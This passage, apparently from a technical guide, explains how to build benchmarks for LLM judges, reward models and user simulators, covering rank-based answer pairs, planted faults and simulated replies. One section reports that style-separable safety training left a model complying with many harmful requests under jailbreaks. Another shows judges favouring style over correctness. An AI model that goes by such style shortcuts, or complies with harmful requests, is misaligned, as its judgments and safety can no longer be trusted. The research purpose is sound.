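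The WildChat result suggests that a builder could get weak answers for free by using the logged answer to each question as its grade 1 answer. Any mistakes in these answers would be ones a real chatbot made, and by the reward model's scores the answers would be worse than a newer model's nearly nine times out of ten. However, the logged answers, like the questions, may be in a judge's training data. They may also be recognisable by their age, for example because they mention an old knowledge cutoff.

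### What ratings imply for the 3,000 pairs

Chatbot Arena turns its visitors' votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If one model is rated d points above another, the probability that a voter prefers its answer is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with a different unit. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and one point on the reward model's scale equals about 174 Elo points. In March 2025, Llama 3.1 8B had a rating of 1176 and Llama 3.2 3B had 1103, a lead of 73 points that gives the larger model a 60% chance of winning a vote. Geng and colleagues used this pair in one experiment. Training the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's still improved it slightly, but the same pairs would be nearly useless as a benchmark.

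If the four models in the running example are spaced 100 points apart, each question gives three pairs with a gap of 100 points, two with a gap of 200 and one with a gap of 300.

| Gap in rating | Pairs | Stronger model wins | Expected votes against the intended order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 1,500 | 64% | 540 |
| 200 points | 1,000 | 76% | 240 |
| 300 points | 500 | 85% | 76 |
| All pairs | 3,000 | 71.5% | 856 |

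If one person voted on every pair, about 856 votes, or 28.5%, would go against the intended order. Under the usual extension of the formula to rankings, a person would put all four answers in the intended order for only about 17% of the questions.

Some of these 856 pairs are not inversions, because the stronger model's answer was better and the voter chose the other one through haste, taste or a different reading of the question. This *rater noise* can be large. Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. Any two students agreed on only 55% to 58% of the pairs, compared with the 33% expected from random choice.

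A rough calculation separates the two. Assume that one answer in each pair is truly better and that a voter picks it with probability q. If a is the share of votes that agree with the intended order, the share of pairs that are inversions is

(q − a) / (2q − 1).

With a = 0.715 and voters who are right 90% of the time, about 695 of the 3,000 pairs are inversions. If voters are right only 80% of the time, about 425 are. Both estimates are rough, because people make most of their errors on close pairs and some pairs have no better answer. Still, it seems safe to expect several hundred inversions in a benchmark like this one.

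A weak model's lucky attempt can easily beat a stronger model's ordinary one, because a rating is an average over many answers and one model's answers to the same question can vary a great deal. Cui and colleagues had a 13B model answer each question up to 16 times and used a reward model to pick the best attempt. With a single attempt, the model beat an older OpenAI model in 76.5% of GPT-4's comparisons. With the best of 16, it won 91.5%. That improvement is about 200 Elo points, the same as the gap between a grade 2 model and a grade 4 model in the running example.

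Models also differ in which questions they answer well, and a strength on a benchmark may not help a particular user. Geng and colleagues noticed in their pairs that the 3B model sometimes explained its reasoning at length where the 1.5B model just gave the answer. Someone who wants to know whether to throw out a sourdough starter may well prefer the shorter answer.

### What a judge can use instead of quality

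Inversions lower a good judge's score, but a bad judge can also score well because answers from strong and weak models differ in ways that have little to do with quality. If those differences follow the models' rank, a judge can use them to recover the intended grade without working out which answer is better.

Length is the easiest clue to measure, but the better answer isn't always the longer one. Kim and colleagues found that it usually was, while in all three of Geng and colleagues' main sets of pairs, the weaker model wrote more. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, averaged 1,041 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, compared with 779 for the 3B model. Geng and colleagues suspect that very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. Yu and colleagues' programs were almost equally long on average, at 194.5 and 189.9 tokens. A builder can test how well length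 alone predicts the better answer by scoring two trivial judges, one that always picks the longer answer and one that always picks the shorter. If either gets well over half of the pairs right, every other judge's score is hard to interpret.

Refusals are also easy to spot, but they are probably a small problem with everyday questions. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up around 2.5% of answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M and less than 1% in WildChat. At those rates, the 2,000 answers in the running example would include at most 50 refusals. Each answer is in three pairs, so refusals would affect up to 150 of the 3,000 pairs. If one model refuses much more often than the others, though, most of these pairs will skew the results in the same direction. The builder also has to decide which answer is better when a strong model refuses a dubious request and a weak one complies.

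A model's general style is the hardest clue to remove. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained a linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds, to separate preferred answers from rejected ones in several sets of training pairs. When GPT-4o had written the preferred answers and a much smaller model the rejected ones, the classifier separated them almost perfectly. When the same small model had written both answers and a reward model had chosen between them, the classifier's scores for the two groups overlapped much more.

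Wang and colleagues studied safety training and found that models trained on the easily separated pairs were much easier to jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 56% of harmful requests after training on the GPT-4o pairs and 16% after training on pairs of its own answers. They concluded that the models had learned to imitate a style. In a related set of pairs, they tried to make the two groups harder to tell apart by matching their average lengths, deleting stray formatting such as leftover speaker labels, and matching how relevant the answers were. These changes didn't help much, as attacks succeeded 51% of the time before them and 49% to 60% after. This suggests that removing the obvious differences isn't enough, but the evidence is indirect because they measured the trained model's safety and didn't report whether the classifier got worse.

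A prompted LLM judge hasn't trained on the benchmark's pairs, so it won't necessarily have learned the same clues as the classifier. It may still rate answers higher for being written the way strong models write. The risk is greater for reward models, because their training data often contains pairs made in the same way, with the strong model's answer marked as better. Such a reward model could do very well on the 3,000 pairs but miss the errors developers most need it to catch, which are those in a strong model's polished answers.

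One useful test is to train a simple classifier on the answers to 250 of the questions, without showing it the questions, and have it predict the grades of the answers to the other 250. The classifier may pick up some real signs of quality, such as coherence, but it can't tell whether an answer fits the question. If it still predicts the grades nearly perfectly, a judge could probably do so without the questions too.

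### Ways to reduce the errors and what they cost

Two of the remedies seem to conflict. Yu and colleagues' results favour taking all the answers from one family, which makes the order more reliable, but Cui and colleagues mixed families so that no style would appear only in good answers. A builder can get most of both benefits by taking all four answers to a question from one family and changing the family between questions. With three families, each would answer about 167 questions. Differences between model sizes within a family would remain, but a judge could no longer score well by favouring one company's style. The builder would have to run 12 models instead of four, and grades would be comparable only within a question, because a grade 2 answer from one family may be as good as a grade 3 answer from another.

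Wider gaps between the models reduce inversions. If neighbouring models in the set of four are 200 points apart instead of 100, the expected number of votes against the order falls from 856 to about 467, or 15.6% of votes. But the weakest model is then 600 points below the strongest and may make mistakes that no current chatbot makes, such as repeating a sentence until it runs out of space. The pairs also get easier, and a judge that can tell a fluent answer from a broken one may still be unable to choose between two good ones. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairs of Qwen 2.5 sizes and found that training gains stopped growing once the average gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point quality scale. Benchmarks have different needs from training, but the widest gap isn't necessarily best for them either.

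A builder can deal with length by selecting pairs so that the longer answer has the higher grade about half of the time. The trivial judges then score about 50%, and answers can still differ in length for good reasons. This seems better than keeping only pairs of similar length, which discards many pairs and sometimes removes real differences in quality. For example, Geng and colleagues' stronger model was better partly because it gave more detail on questions of fact.

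Another option is to sample many answers from one model and use a reward model to pick out better and worse ones, as in Wang and colleagues' safest training set. This removes most differences in style, but the intended grades then depend on the reward model's scores, which makes them a poor basis for testing other reward models.

Automatically cleaning up the labels introduces the same circularity. If GPT-4o agrees with the intended order on 80% of the pairs, dropping the other 20% will probably remove many inversions, but it will also remove every pair on which GPT-4o was wrong and the label was right. GPT-4o would then get a perfect score on the remaining pairs if it repeated its earlier choices, and judges with similar preferences would also gain an advantage. Automatic filtering is more acceptable when the benchmark tests chatbots or satisfaction estimators, but only a separate set of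 human labels can show how well the filtering worked.

Human checks are the most reliable remedy and the most expensive. If three people each compare the same 300 randomly chosen pairs, their 900 comparisons show the share of pairs that go against the expected order, to within about five percentage points. That is enough to report an error rate next to the benchmark's scores, but it leaves the other 2,700 labels unchecked. To correct all the labels, three people would each have to rank the four answers to all 500 questions, a total of 1,500 rankings and 6,000 answer readings.

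The people checking the pairs should be able to call a tie, and the builder should drop pairs that most of them consider equal. GPT-4 isn't a good substitute for these people because it may call fewer ties. On one set of questions in Cui and colleagues' study, the human majority called 17.6% of the pairs ties, while GPT-4 called 8.8%. Dropping ties leaves questions that are harder than what people usually ask, even if the original 500 were a random sample, because the dropped pairs come mostly from questions that every model answers well.

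### When the weakest model is already good enough

The method depends on the weakest model answering noticeably worse, which is less and less true for everyday questions. In Geng and colleagues' study, GPT-4o rated the answers of Qwen 2.5 3B, a 2024 model that can run on a laptop, 3.98 out of 5 on average. The preferred answers in the original Tülu 3 data, which GPT-4o had picked from the output of much larger models, averaged less than half a point higher, at 4.44. Models of every size have improved since then.

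All four models in a benchmark built today would probably tell the sourdough baker to keep the starter and feed it. The answers would still carry grades from 1 to 4. If there is no real difference in a share s of the pairs, a judge that reads perfectly has to guess on those, and the best score it can expect is

1 − s/2,

even if all the other labels are right. With s at 60%, that is 70%. A judge that recognises the styles of all four models and always picks the higher-ranked one could get 100%.

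A good answer mislabelled as grade 1 also gives the simulated user nothing to complain about, so the chatbot has no failure to recover from. If the satisfaction estimator's labels come from the intended grades, its correct prediction that the user is happy will be scored as wrong.

A builder can respond by choosing harder questions, which makes the sample less representative, or by using older and smaller models, whose faults may no longer be typical. They can also make a capable model worse on purpose, as ConvApparel did with its bad shopping assistant. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that prompts can have a large effect. Better examples in the prompt raised the 7B model from 12 wins to 52, a bigger gain than moving from 7B to 30B with ordinary examples. However, those models had no training as chatbots, and current ones probably depend less on the examples in their prompts. With a vague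 instruction to answer badly, as with a weak model, the builder can record that the answer should be worse but not what is wrong with it.

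## Making answers whose faults are known

If the builder controls what goes wrong in an answer, they can check whether a judge detected that fault or a chatbot corrected it. They can add a fault to a good answer, have a model answer a slightly different question, or sample many answers and test each one for correctness.

### Adding a fault to a good answer

To make a corrupted answer, the builder gives a model the question, a good answer and a kind of error to introduce, and tells it to change as little as possible. The model returns the altered answer and a log of the change. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used four kinds of error. On the sourdough answer, they might look like this:

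| Kind of error | Good answer | Corrupted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect swapped | It smells because it's hungry. | It's hungry because it smells. |
| Crucial detail left out | Throw it out only if you see mould or pink or orange streaks. | (sentence deleted) |
| Wrong thing named | Feed it equal weights of flour and water. | Feed it equal weights of sugar and water. |
| Logic reversed | Throw it out only if you see mould. | Throw it out unless you see mould. |

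These faults do very different amounts of harm. A reader told that the starter is hungry because it smells will still feed it and save it, but one who follows the reversed rule will throw out a healthy starter and keep a mouldy one. So the builder knows which answer in a pair is worse, but not how much worse it is.

It is still more certain which answer is better than in a pair from two different models, because the rest of the text is the same. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked LLM judges which of two answers was better overall and which had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity or detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons on individual qualities, so much of their disagreement was about which qualities matter most. If two answers differ only in one error, judges have no other difference to weigh against it.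 The original answer is still better even if it had other mistakes, unless the change accidentally corrects one.

Four corrupted versions of an answer are each known to be worse than the original, but their order relative to one another is unknown. A builder who needs four graded answers can instead add faults cumulatively, so that the original is grade 4, the version with one fault is grade 3, the version with two is grade 2, and the version with three is grade 1. The order within all six pairs is then known, provided each added fault makes the answer worse.

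### Checking that the faults are real

Don-Yehiya and colleagues started with 500 hard prompts from Arena-Hard 2.0, which include software problems, maths questions and logic puzzles. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 and had Gemini 3 Flash make one altered version of each answer for each kind of corruption, 2,000 in all. They did the same with 250 creative writing prompts.

Human annotators then checked 96 of the corrupted answers. They found that 59 of the 64 answers to hard prompts (92.2%) would mislead or fail the user. Of the other five, two were borderline, two were on subjects the annotators didn't know, and one was still acceptable. With so few items, the true share could be from about 83% to 97%. The annotators also read the log of each change, and on unfamiliar subjects they could accept the log's explanation if they found it convincing, which may have raised the 92.2% figure slightly.

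On creative writing, only 19 of 32 corruptions (59.4%) made the answer wrong. This makes sense because a story can still work with a different place name or a different cause for an event. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left creative writing out of their main results. Everyday questions probably fall in between, since advice can be wrong but often allows alternatives.

### How much feedback helps a model repair a fault

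Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three simulated user replies to each corrupted answer. One gave the correction, one pointed to the problem, and one only said that the answer was wrong. Its instructions were to keep them short, casual and slightly lazy. For the answer with sugar in it, the replies might be "wait, it's flour not sugar", "are you sure about the sugar?" and "nope".

Two models then tried to improve the corrupted answers, with or without one of these replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was given the fix, judged whether each revision had repaired the fault.

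| Reply given to the model | Gemini 3 Flash (large) | Qwen3-8B (small) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The two middle rows come from a subset of 400 corrupted answers. Elsewhere the paper reports the small model's rates as 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the fix, a slightly larger gain.

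The large model repaired most faults when it had only a general instruction to improve the answer. In a recovery test, a strong chatbot would probably correct such faults whatever the user said, which would make it hard to measure how well it uses the reply. A bare "wrong" added only 3.4 points. The large model repaired fewer swaps of cause and effect after a bare "wrong" (79.6%) than with no feedback (84.8%), but this could be chance, as there were about 100 items per kind of error.

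The simulated users also know more than many real ones. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the replies together with the fault, so its users always notice the error and are right about it. A real user who asks about the smell of a starter may not know that sugar is a mistake.

For comparison, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested 1,000 examples of real feedback from ShareLM, a collection of public conversations. They first had a model remove feedback that reflected one user's taste or situation, such as a late request for a vegan version of a recipe. This removed about half. With the remaining feedback, the large model's repair rate rose from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%.

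These figures are much less reliable than those for planted faults. Agreement between automatic and human decisions, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.81 for planted faults and 0.24 for natural ones. If a user only writes that something is wrong, neither a person nor a model can be sure what would fix it. The comparison of the two revisions also favours the one made with feedback, because a revision passes if it does what the user asked, and only that one came from a model that had read the request.

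### When a judge prefers the answer that is still wrong

Developers often can't check for a specific repair, so they ask a judge which of two answers is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the large model's revisions of answers with planted faults this way. It preferred the revision made without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one made with feedback in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. That preference may be reasonable, because both revisions often fixed the fault. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked separately at the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed it.

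| Source of the fault | Model that revised the answer | Cases | Judge chose the repaired answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.9% |
| Natural | Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34% |
| Natural | Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54% |

The judge did poorly here, although it easily detects the same faults in other comparisons. When it compared the original answers with the corrupted ones, it preferred the original 96.6% to 99.4% of the time, depending on the kind of error. Those pairs differed only in the error, while two revisions also differ in wording, layout and detail. The revisions made without feedback contained a larger share of purely stylistic changes, and the judge seems to have favored those changes.

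Another explanation is that models have trouble judging what they can't repair. To test this, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's revisions. It chose the repaired answer in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the fault without help, but in 72.2% of those where it had needed feedback. In a smaller trial with revisions by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the repaired answer 95.2% of the time. So the problem may be worst when the judge and the model it judges have similar abilities or come from the same family.

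Some of the apparent errors probably come from how the cases were chosen. Gemini 3 Flash repaired about 1,726 of the 2,000 planted faults without feedback. If the automatic check wrongly failed just 3% of the model's successful repairs, both answers would be fine in about 50 of the 205 cases, and the judge could reasonably prefer either. Given the kappa of 0.24, this problem must be much worse for the natural cases. The 34% and 54% figures are a reason to worry about judges, but they are poor estimates of how often judges are wrong.

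Liu, Zhang and Choi had argued that feedback in chat logs is too noisy to help much. They had found that a reward model preferred answers regenerated from scratch to answers that used the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that this automatic comparison missed the repairs, which seems plausible for at least part of the earlier result. However, their simulated feedback was accurate by design, and they had filtered the real feedback. Their results are good evidence that accurate feedback helps models fix specific faults, but it is still unclear how much of the feedback in an ordinary log is good enough.

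A builder who planted the faults can largely avoid the problem when scoring recovery. They can give the scoring model the log of the change, so the model doesn't have to find the fault and only has to check whether the chatbot's next turn corrects it.

### Answering a slightly different question

Users often get an answer that is correct but doesn't address what they asked. To produce one on purpose, the builder has a model alter the question and answer the new version well. The sourdough question might become "what can i make with sourdough starter i'd otherwise throw out". A good answer to that would suggest crackers or pancakes, which doesn't help someone who wants to know whether to keep the starter.

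Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, used this method at Meta to train a judge without human labels. They selected 20,582 reasoning prompts from WildChat and had a Mixtral model answer each prompt and an altered version of it. They then trained Llama 3 70B to prefer the answer to the original prompt. In each round, the model learned from the previous round's judgments that had picked the right answer. After five rounds, its score on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models and judges, rose from 75.4 to 88.3. The same model reached 85.6 when trained on human-labelled data.

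The largest gain, from 58.9 to 84.2, was in the Chat Hard category, which also uses answers to altered questions. On MT-Bench, agreement with human preferences rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice at spotting one kind of fault.

The method fails when the two questions are too similar. If the altered question is "how do i get rid of the nail polish smell in my starter", the best advice is still to feed the starter, and the supposedly worse answer is about as good as the other. Wang and colleagues sampled 15 judgments for each pair and dropped the pair if no judgment agreed with the label. Like other automatic filters, this one probably also removed correctly labeled pairs that were hard to judge, so for a benchmark, people should check the labels instead.

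### Sampling answers and checking them

If a question has a known solution, the builder can use mistakes that a model makes on its own. Suppose someone has 50 g of starter and asks how much flour and water to add for a 1:2:2 feed. The right answer is 100 g of each. The builder samples ten answers from one model, finds that seven give 100 g and three give 50 g, and pairs a right answer with a wrong one.

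In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) made 350 such pairs from difficult questions on academic subjects, reasoning, maths and coding. They kept only questions that GPT-4o answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Taking both answers from one model kept the style consistent, so judges couldn't use style to choose between them. Automatic checks sometimes rejected a correct solution because of its format, so a second model also checked each answer, and the researchers dropped answers on which the two checks disagreed.

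Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and inconsistent choices counted as wrong. A judge that guessed afresh each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. GPT-4o scored 56.6%, which is well above that baseline, though Tan and colleagues call it only slightly better than guessing. Models' scores at solving the same questions were mostly close to their scores as judges, which fits the later finding that models struggle to judge what they can't repair.

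The method puts the model that wrote the answers at a disadvantage, because the builder keeps only questions that this model finds difficult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on pairs of its own answers. The pairs also become easier as models improve. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, April 2026) reported 87.4% for the open model Qwen3.5-35B on both sets of pairs combined, although with a different scoring method. A builder can repeat the procedure with a newer model and harder questions.

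*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to real users' questions. In most parts of the benchmark, each question has one correct and three incorrect answers, and the reward model must give the correct one the highest score, so random guessing scores 25%. In the running example, this design would give 1,500 pairs with a known order instead of 3,000, because it doesn't rank the three incorrect answers against each other.

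The researchers' 183 maths questions came without solutions, so they sampled answers from several models, provisionally treated the most common result as correct, and then checked every item by hand. For another part of the benchmark, they added to each question a requirement that a program can verify, such as answering without the letter u. All the answers to such a question come from the same model, so an answer that breaks the rule is unlikely to be much better than the others in other ways.

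Few everyday questions have a solution that a program can check. Adding a requirement that a program can check allows automatic labelling, but the label then only shows whether the answer met that requirement. For example, an answer about sourdough could meet a requirement to avoid the letter "u" and still give bad advice.

### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Models often detect planted faults more easily than natural ones. For the part of RewardBench 2 that tests factual accuracy, Malik and colleagues collected wrong answers from models answering normally and from models told to make subtle errors. Reward models did worst when all the wrong answers were natural. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for automatic reviewers of scientific papers, also reports that every system tested did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions.

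In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o planted errors in 2,092 answers, and most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most measures. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro rework both answers in 139 pairs to make the choice harder, and scores fell to between 51.1% and 76.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on this harder set but got only 36.7% of the omissions right, a rough figure because there were just 30 of them. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar weakness. Its judges found most of the false findings that researchers had added to medical reports, but undercounted missing findings when there was more than one. A benchmark with few omissions could therefore make judges look better than they are.

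How hard planted errors are to detect also depends on which model plants them. Li and colleagues found that errors planted by a Claude model were up to 40 percentage points harder to detect than GPT-4o's at the same rated subtlety. On most measures, the judges' ranking stayed much the same whichever model planted the errors, so a builder can trust the ranking more than the absolute scores.

Inserted errors may not be an adequate substitute for natural ones, even when the two closely match. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models to notice errors inserted into worked multiplication problems. The inserted errors covered at least 95% of the mistakes in a sample of the models' own work, yet one model recognised 83% of inserted errors and only 20% of natural ones. Part of the gap may arise because models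 struggle to spot their own mistakes, so other judges might do better.

Planted faults can also look convincing individually but be unrealistic as a group. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 164 of 196 model-written submissions for human work and rated the models' errors as more plausible than real students' errors. But the models mostly produced neat programs with a single logical mistake, while the students' errors were messier.

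Bad answers to everyday questions are often messy in this way. The poor sourdough answer from the opening example makes true but general remarks about smells and hygiene, which none of the four corruptions would produce. A builder could ask a model to replace each specific instruction with a general remark and log what it removed. The result would be closer to the bad answers users see, but this method changes most of the answer, so people would have to confirm that the new version is worse.

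Generation can also go wrong without anyone noticing. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) describes a setting that accidentally cut off one model's wrong answers after five tokens. One judge then appeared 32 percentage points less accurate in Turkish than in English. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 to 500 items, but disappeared once the setting was fixed. Ballı found the fault only by reading the answers, and recommends reading 15 to 20 from each condition before calculating anything.

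Corrupted answers make some of this checking easier, because a program can compare each one with its original. If the two are identical, the model did not add the fault. If they differ in every sentence, the model probably made changes that are missing from the log. For medical answers, *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) adds a model that checks whether each error is of the intended type, could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and fits the surrounding text. Clinicians also review the results.

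### When to use known faults

Known faults work better than model rank when even the weakest suitable model answers most of the questions well. They are also better for recovery tests, where the scorer needs to know what the chatbot should correct, and for finding which kinds of error a judge misses. If the questions have checkable solutions, sampled answers are better than planted faults because their mistakes are natural.

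For a satisfaction estimator, answers from weaker models or old logs are usually safer than answers with planted faults. A user who doesn't notice that an answer about sourdough lacks a warning about mould may thank the assistant and leave, so a planted fault is a poor label for dissatisfaction.

A builder who wants to test several systems can combine the methods. Each question could have a strong model's answer, a corrupted version of it, an answer to an altered question and an answer from an older model. The builder should report results separately for each type of worse answer, because a judge that finds every planted error may still mistake a fluent answer to the wrong question for a good one.

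## Writing the simulated replies

The running example now has 2,000 answers, and each one needs a user's reaction to complete the exchange. A language model can write these replies in minutes, but they will resemble real ones only if the builder knows how real users react, including that they often don't reply at all.

### What real users do after an answer

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) turned 384,336 WildChat conversations into about 1.3 million training examples for a user simulator, one for each user message and one for the end of each conversation. The conversations must therefore have contained about 919,000 user messages, and about 42% of the chatbot's answers got no reply. The same calculation with the counts in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, which filtered WildChat differently, gives 36%. Whether a user leaves is weak evidence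 of how good the answer was, because both satisfied and annoyed users leave.

Users who do reply can give feedback in several ways:

| Kind of feedback | Example after an answer about the sourdough starter |
|---|---|
| Rephrasing the question | so do i throw it out or not |
| Correcting the assistant | i meant the starter, not the baked bread |
| Complaining | that doesnt help at all |
| Asking for clarification | what do you mean by proper storage |
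| Praising | perfect, thank you |

Complaints and praise are the easiest replies to interpret. A correction may only mean that the user worded the question badly, and people ask for clarification of good answers as well as bad ones.

Three papers have used language models to measure how common feedback is in WildChat. *Training User Simulators* used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label 238,636 replies as critique, praise or neutral. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used one of OpenAI's open models to label 10,000 replies in much the same way. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o look for nine signs of satisfaction, including jokes and personal details, and nine of dissatisfaction.

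| Study | Share of | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training User Simulators* | replies | 14.15% | 1.26% |
| Peng and colleagues | replies | 17% | 1% |
| Shi and colleagues | user messages | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | conversations | 9.1% | 3.7% |

Shi and colleagues' total seems to include opening messages, which come before there is any answer to react to. Without them, their negative rate would be about 5.8%. The rest of the gap probably comes from different definitions and from labelling errors, since GPT-4o agreed only moderately with people on dissatisfaction (a kappa of 0.50).

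The rate of pushback a study reports depends on how it defines pushback. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) counted corrections, complaints and "pushback" separately in real WildChat conversations with several turns. Users corrected an error in 17.0% of the conversations and complained in 4.1%, but the "pushback" category appeared in only 2.1%. A builder who used 2.1% as the overall rate of pushback would make the simulated users far too meek, because corrections and complaints are also pushback in the ordinary sense.

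Much higher figures usually come from other kinds of users or a selected sample. *Training User Simulators* cites a pushback rate of 44% from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations with coding agents. That rate includes interruptions as well as corrections, and programmers can see at once when code doesn't run. The paper's own test set has critiques in 37% of replies, because the researchers selected half of its conversations to contain at least one.

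Most replies don't judge the answer. When Peng and colleagues read a sample of 200 replies, about 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. If that holds for all 10,000 replies, about 70% of them are unrelated new requests. A simulator that always comments on the answer will therefore be wrong most of the time.

Negative replies can also follow good answers. Peng and colleagues found users complaining when a chatbot had correctly refused a request. They corrected just 572 labels based on such complaints in a reward model's training data. Without the corrections, the model's accuracy on questions where refusing is right fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. If one of the 500 questions calls for a refusal, an angry reply to the grade 4 answer may be realistic.

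At these rates, about 800 of 2,000 answers in an ordinary log would get no reply, and roughly 1,000 would get a neutral one, 170 a critical one and 15 some praise. The benchmark should contain more criticism than that, because many of its answers are deliberately bad. But if simulated users thank the assistant 500 times, something is wrong with the simulator.

### Four ways to build the simulator

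Every simulator receives the question and the answer. The main methods differ in what else the model receives and in what it writes.

| Method | Also receives | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | a goal, a description of the user, advice on style | a reply |
| Prompted model with a real user's profile | the same, plus that user's habits and quotations | a reply |
| Model fine-tuned on user messages | usually a one-sentence goal | a reply or a marker that ends the conversation |
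| Fine-tuned model with a hidden assessment | usually a one-sentence goal | private thoughts and a rating, then a reply |

**Prompting a model with a goal and a persona** is the usual method because it needs no training. The prompt in *Training User Simulators*, for example, tells the model that users make typos and tend to be lazy, and warns it not to overdo this.

Tennenholtz and colleagues show how much the prompt can change a conversation. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro describe the users in real WildChat conversations, then gave those descriptions to a prompted simulator.

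| Simulated or real user | Average turns | Conversations with highly detailed requests | Conversations where the user refines a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 4.31 | 11.5% | 48.4% |
| Prompt with persona and goal | 7.85 | 38.5% | 18.5% |
| Prompt with a summary of the conversation | 8.62 | 41.2% | 17.8% |
| The same summary with a length limit | 4.45 | 38.2% | 19.5% |
| Model fine-tuned on user messages, no description | 3.55 | 11.3% | 32.3% |

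A real user might ask for a poem, read it and then ask for a shorter one. The description is based on the whole conversation and already mentions the shorter poem, so the simulated user can ask for it at the start. The simulator also tends to keep talking until everything in the description has come up. A length limit corrects the number of turns but barely changes the unnatural behaviour.

The running example has only one reply per answer, but the turn counts still matter because they show how rarely the simulated users leave. If users were equally likely to leave after every answer, the real users' average of 4.31 turns would mean they leave after 23% of answers, and the simulated users' average of 7.85 turns would mean 13%. Real users leave more often than 23%, since the comparison excludes single-turn conversations.

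A persona can also make the simulator overact. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared six simulator models on customer-service tasks, some of which describe the user's mood. Llama 3 70B, told that it was extremely distraught, wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o just said it was really upset. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with such instructions and 514 without them. The same prompt may therefore produce very different simulated users with different models.

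**Adding a real user's habits.** Zhu and colleagues instead describe real users. GPT-4o read the conversations of 7,275 WildChat users and wrote up to 15 commands for imitating each one, with quotations as examples. One command is to ask for more options when unsatisfied, and one of its quotations, "share 10 more", shows the simulator how far to take this habit.

They then simulated 600 real conversations with and without these profiles. GPT-4o judged whether the simulated and real users matched in five respects, such as patience, writing style and technical knowledge. With profiles, the average match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. The rate for writing style rose from 6.2% to 26.2%, so most simulated users still didn't write like the person they were imitating.

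Some of the improvement may come from leaked information. The researchers removed any quotation taken from the conversation under test. But in 150 of the 600 cases the user had no other conversations, so the commands in those profiles came from the conversation that the simulator was supposed to reproduce.

A builder could make profiles for the running example from other conversations by the same 500 people. This would work for only a minority, because two-thirds of the users in Zhu and colleagues' collection had just one conversation. The others could get a random profile from someone who writes in a similar way. All four answers to a question should go to the same simulated user. Otherwise, the second answer may draw a complaint only because its simulated user was less patient.

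**Training on users' messages.** Chatbots are trained to be helpful, thorough and clear, so they are poorly suited to playing a user who types "SHORTER". Naous and colleagues instead trained a model called UserLM-8b to write the user's side of WildChat conversations. It learned to predict each user message from the conversation so far and a one-sentence goal, and to produce a special marker when the user left. They included the goal so that the simulator could be steered toward a task, and kept it vague because the simulator would mostly repeat a detailed one.

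They measured the result with *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds real text easy to predict. For N tokens x₁ to x_N, it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})).

A perplexity of 4 means a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 4.3 on messages from WildChat users it had not seen, while the chatbot version of the same Llama model had 21.4 when prompted to act as a user. On PRISM, a separate collection of conversations, the figures were 7.4 and 36.3. Starting from a model with no training as an assistant also worked better than retraining a chatbot.

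UserLM-8b's weakness is reliability. Gul and colleagues checked simulated conversations for copying the goal word for word, repeating an earlier message, and slipping into the assistant's role. About 52% of UserLM-8b's conversations had at least one of these faults. The check also flagged 12% of real conversations, so it is somewhat strict, and a model has fewer chances to fail in a single reply than in a whole conversation. Even so, a builder who uses a model like this should filter its output.

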